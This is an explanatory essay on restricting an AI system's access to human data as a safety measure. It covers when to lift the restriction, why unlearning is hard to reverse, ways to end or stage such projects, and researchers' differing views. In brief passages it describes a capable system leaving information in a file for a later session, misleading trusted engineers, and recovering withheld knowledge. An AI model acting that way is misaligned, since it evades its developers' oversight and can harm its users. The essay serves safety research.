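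Anyone who accepts the argument for never lifting the restriction should also ask why the system is running at all. After 50 months, the restriction in the example removes 0.0025 percentage points of risk a month, and almost 1 percent remains, about 400 times as much. If the possible loss is terrible enough to justify the restriction for such a small reduction, the developers should shut the system down unless running it is worth at least 400 times the benefits lost to the restriction.

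Some people would refuse to weigh a catastrophe against usefulness. They could instead set a ceiling on the monthly risk, such as the 1 percent per company that the AI Futures Project gives as an illustration. If the ceiling were 0.5 percent, the restricted system in the example would exceed it after about four months. Dropping the restriction then would raise the risk further, so the developers would have to add other safeguards or turn the system off.

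### Why the decision is hard to reverse

Developers can give a restricted system human data at any time, but they have no reliable way to make a system forget what it has learned. Removing knowledge after training worked poorly in the experiments on biology and medicine, and newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a test of forgetting selected facts while keeping other abilities, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other methods. Both methods did worse after one round of retraining on the forgotten material.

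A model may even recover facts that the retraining did not include. In one kind of test, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and then ask about the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which models recovered more than 88 percent of what leading methods had supposedly made them forget. If the same is true of knowledge about people, a few pages about people might bring back much of what developers had tried to remove.

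Restoring the restriction partway through pretraining would not work well either. Rathi and Radford started filtering at different points in training and found that starting 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective. Returning to the restriction therefore means training again from the start or from a copy saved before the system received human data. Saving a copy costs little, but going back to it would mean losing everything the system had learned since.

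Waiting can therefore make sense when the restriction's benefit is uncertain. Suppose that after ten months, developers think there is an equal chance that the restriction still removes 0.5 points of risk a month or no longer removes any. On average it removes 0.25 points, which exactly offsets its drawbacks, so the rule doesn't favor either choice. But a month of testing would show whether the restriction still works. If it does, and its benefit then halves over the next six months, keeping it for those six months yields a net gain of about 0.66 percent of L. There is an even chance of that result, so developers who lift the restriction before testing lose an option worth about 0.33 percent of L.

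The argument for waiting depends on how good the test is, and waiting also gives the system more time to settle on its own goals.

### Three ways out

Gan, following Bostrom, distinguishes two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from using a system of a given ability and accumulates month by month. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on the size of the step, not how quickly the developers take it. The stopping rule includes only state hazard. Giving a restricted system human data would also be such a step, so the delay helps only if the developers use it to prepare.

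*Ending the project on schedule* avoids that step. In the example, the hazard after ten months is 0.75 percent a month with the restriction and 1 percent without it. Shutting the system down removes the hazard entirely, and the developers keep the results. This suits a project with a clear end, such as a search for a battery material, but not a general research assistant, which can always take on another problem. Developers may want to extend a project that is going well, so they could agree at the start that only an outside body can extend it. Deleting the system's parameters after shutdown would stop anyone from adding human data later.

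*Supplying knowledge piece by piece* makes relaxing the restriction easier to reverse. Filtered models can use withheld knowledge when it appears in a prompt. This is a weakness when anyone can download the models, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could help a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could connect the model to databases of dual-use knowledge only when serving trusted users.

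Developers could treat human data in a similar way. They might give a system designing a transit network a table of walking speeds and wheelchair widths for one session, then erase its memory and keep the session records out of later training. They could start with facts that reveal little about how people judge things, such as body measurements, and withhold complaints and reviewers' comments for as long as possible.

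A piece of data could still cause harm under this approach. A capable system might use what it learned within the same session, or leave information in a file that a later session could read. In Gan's model, dividing a step into smaller ones does not reduce the total step hazard. Smaller steps help only if the developers test the system after each one and are willing to withdraw the data.

For dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford suggest keeping two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. They argue that the developer would not need to train the complete model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training and adding the withheld material later would be reasonably efficient. They expect the same step to be quite expensive for an attacker. That may be true if the attacker must first steal the parameters, but the small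 filtered models described earlier recovered missing knowledge with little compute once someone could retrain them.

Giving the full model only to trusted users suits human data less well than dangerous biology. It helps with biology because the main worry is what a user might do. With human data, the worry is what the system might do to its users. A trustworthy engineer is no harder to mislead than anyone else, and may have access to more that a system could exploit.

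The public would also have more use for the complete version. Dividing the versions by ability would make more sense. The developer could withhold human data from its most capable system, which a small team would use for mathematics and engineering, and offer the public a weaker model trained on human text. The two would have to run on separate networks so that the restricted system could not access the public one.

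### Who would start at all

The three researchers who debated the restriction most directly disagreed about whether it was worth trying.

Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore the restriction without abandoning human oversight. He thought it was neglected, because most safety plans he knew of relied on human models. He was also less sure of its risks than of those of the plans he already distrusted, and he thought it was worth studying because it might turn out better. He described himself as doing science rather than engineering, so he was suggesting what to study and was not proposing that a company adopt the restriction.

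Shah favored putting effort into oversight. He said he preferred a plan that was likely to work and could halve the risk to one that was unlikely to work at all. He also wanted to improve the way AI was already developing instead of redirecting it. He thought developers would have adopted human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, because it is much easier than writing down a goal. What he learned in the conversation about feedback on reasoning made him slightly more interested in the restriction, but not enough to put resources into it.

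Christiano would have considered hiding information about people only if his other approaches had failed, although he acknowledged that doing so would defeat the specific arguments he had recently made for why honest question-answering is hard to train.

In the stopping rule, Garrabrant and Shah would disagree mostly about r and c. Garrabrant's doubts about oversight would make r large, and Shah's confidence in it would make r small. If oversight lowered the unrestricted hazard in the example from 1 to 0.4 percent, the restriction would remove only 0.2 percentage points a month and would not be worth starting. Christiano's objection concerns how quickly the benefit fades. If the benefit halved every month, the developers would stop after seven weeks, perhaps before pretraining had finished.

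None of the three appears to have published a change of mind about the restriction since 2021. They gave their advice before the 2025 and 2026 experiments on filtered models, and when models trained on human text were much less capable than they are now. Progress since then has probably made doing without human data a greater sacrifice.
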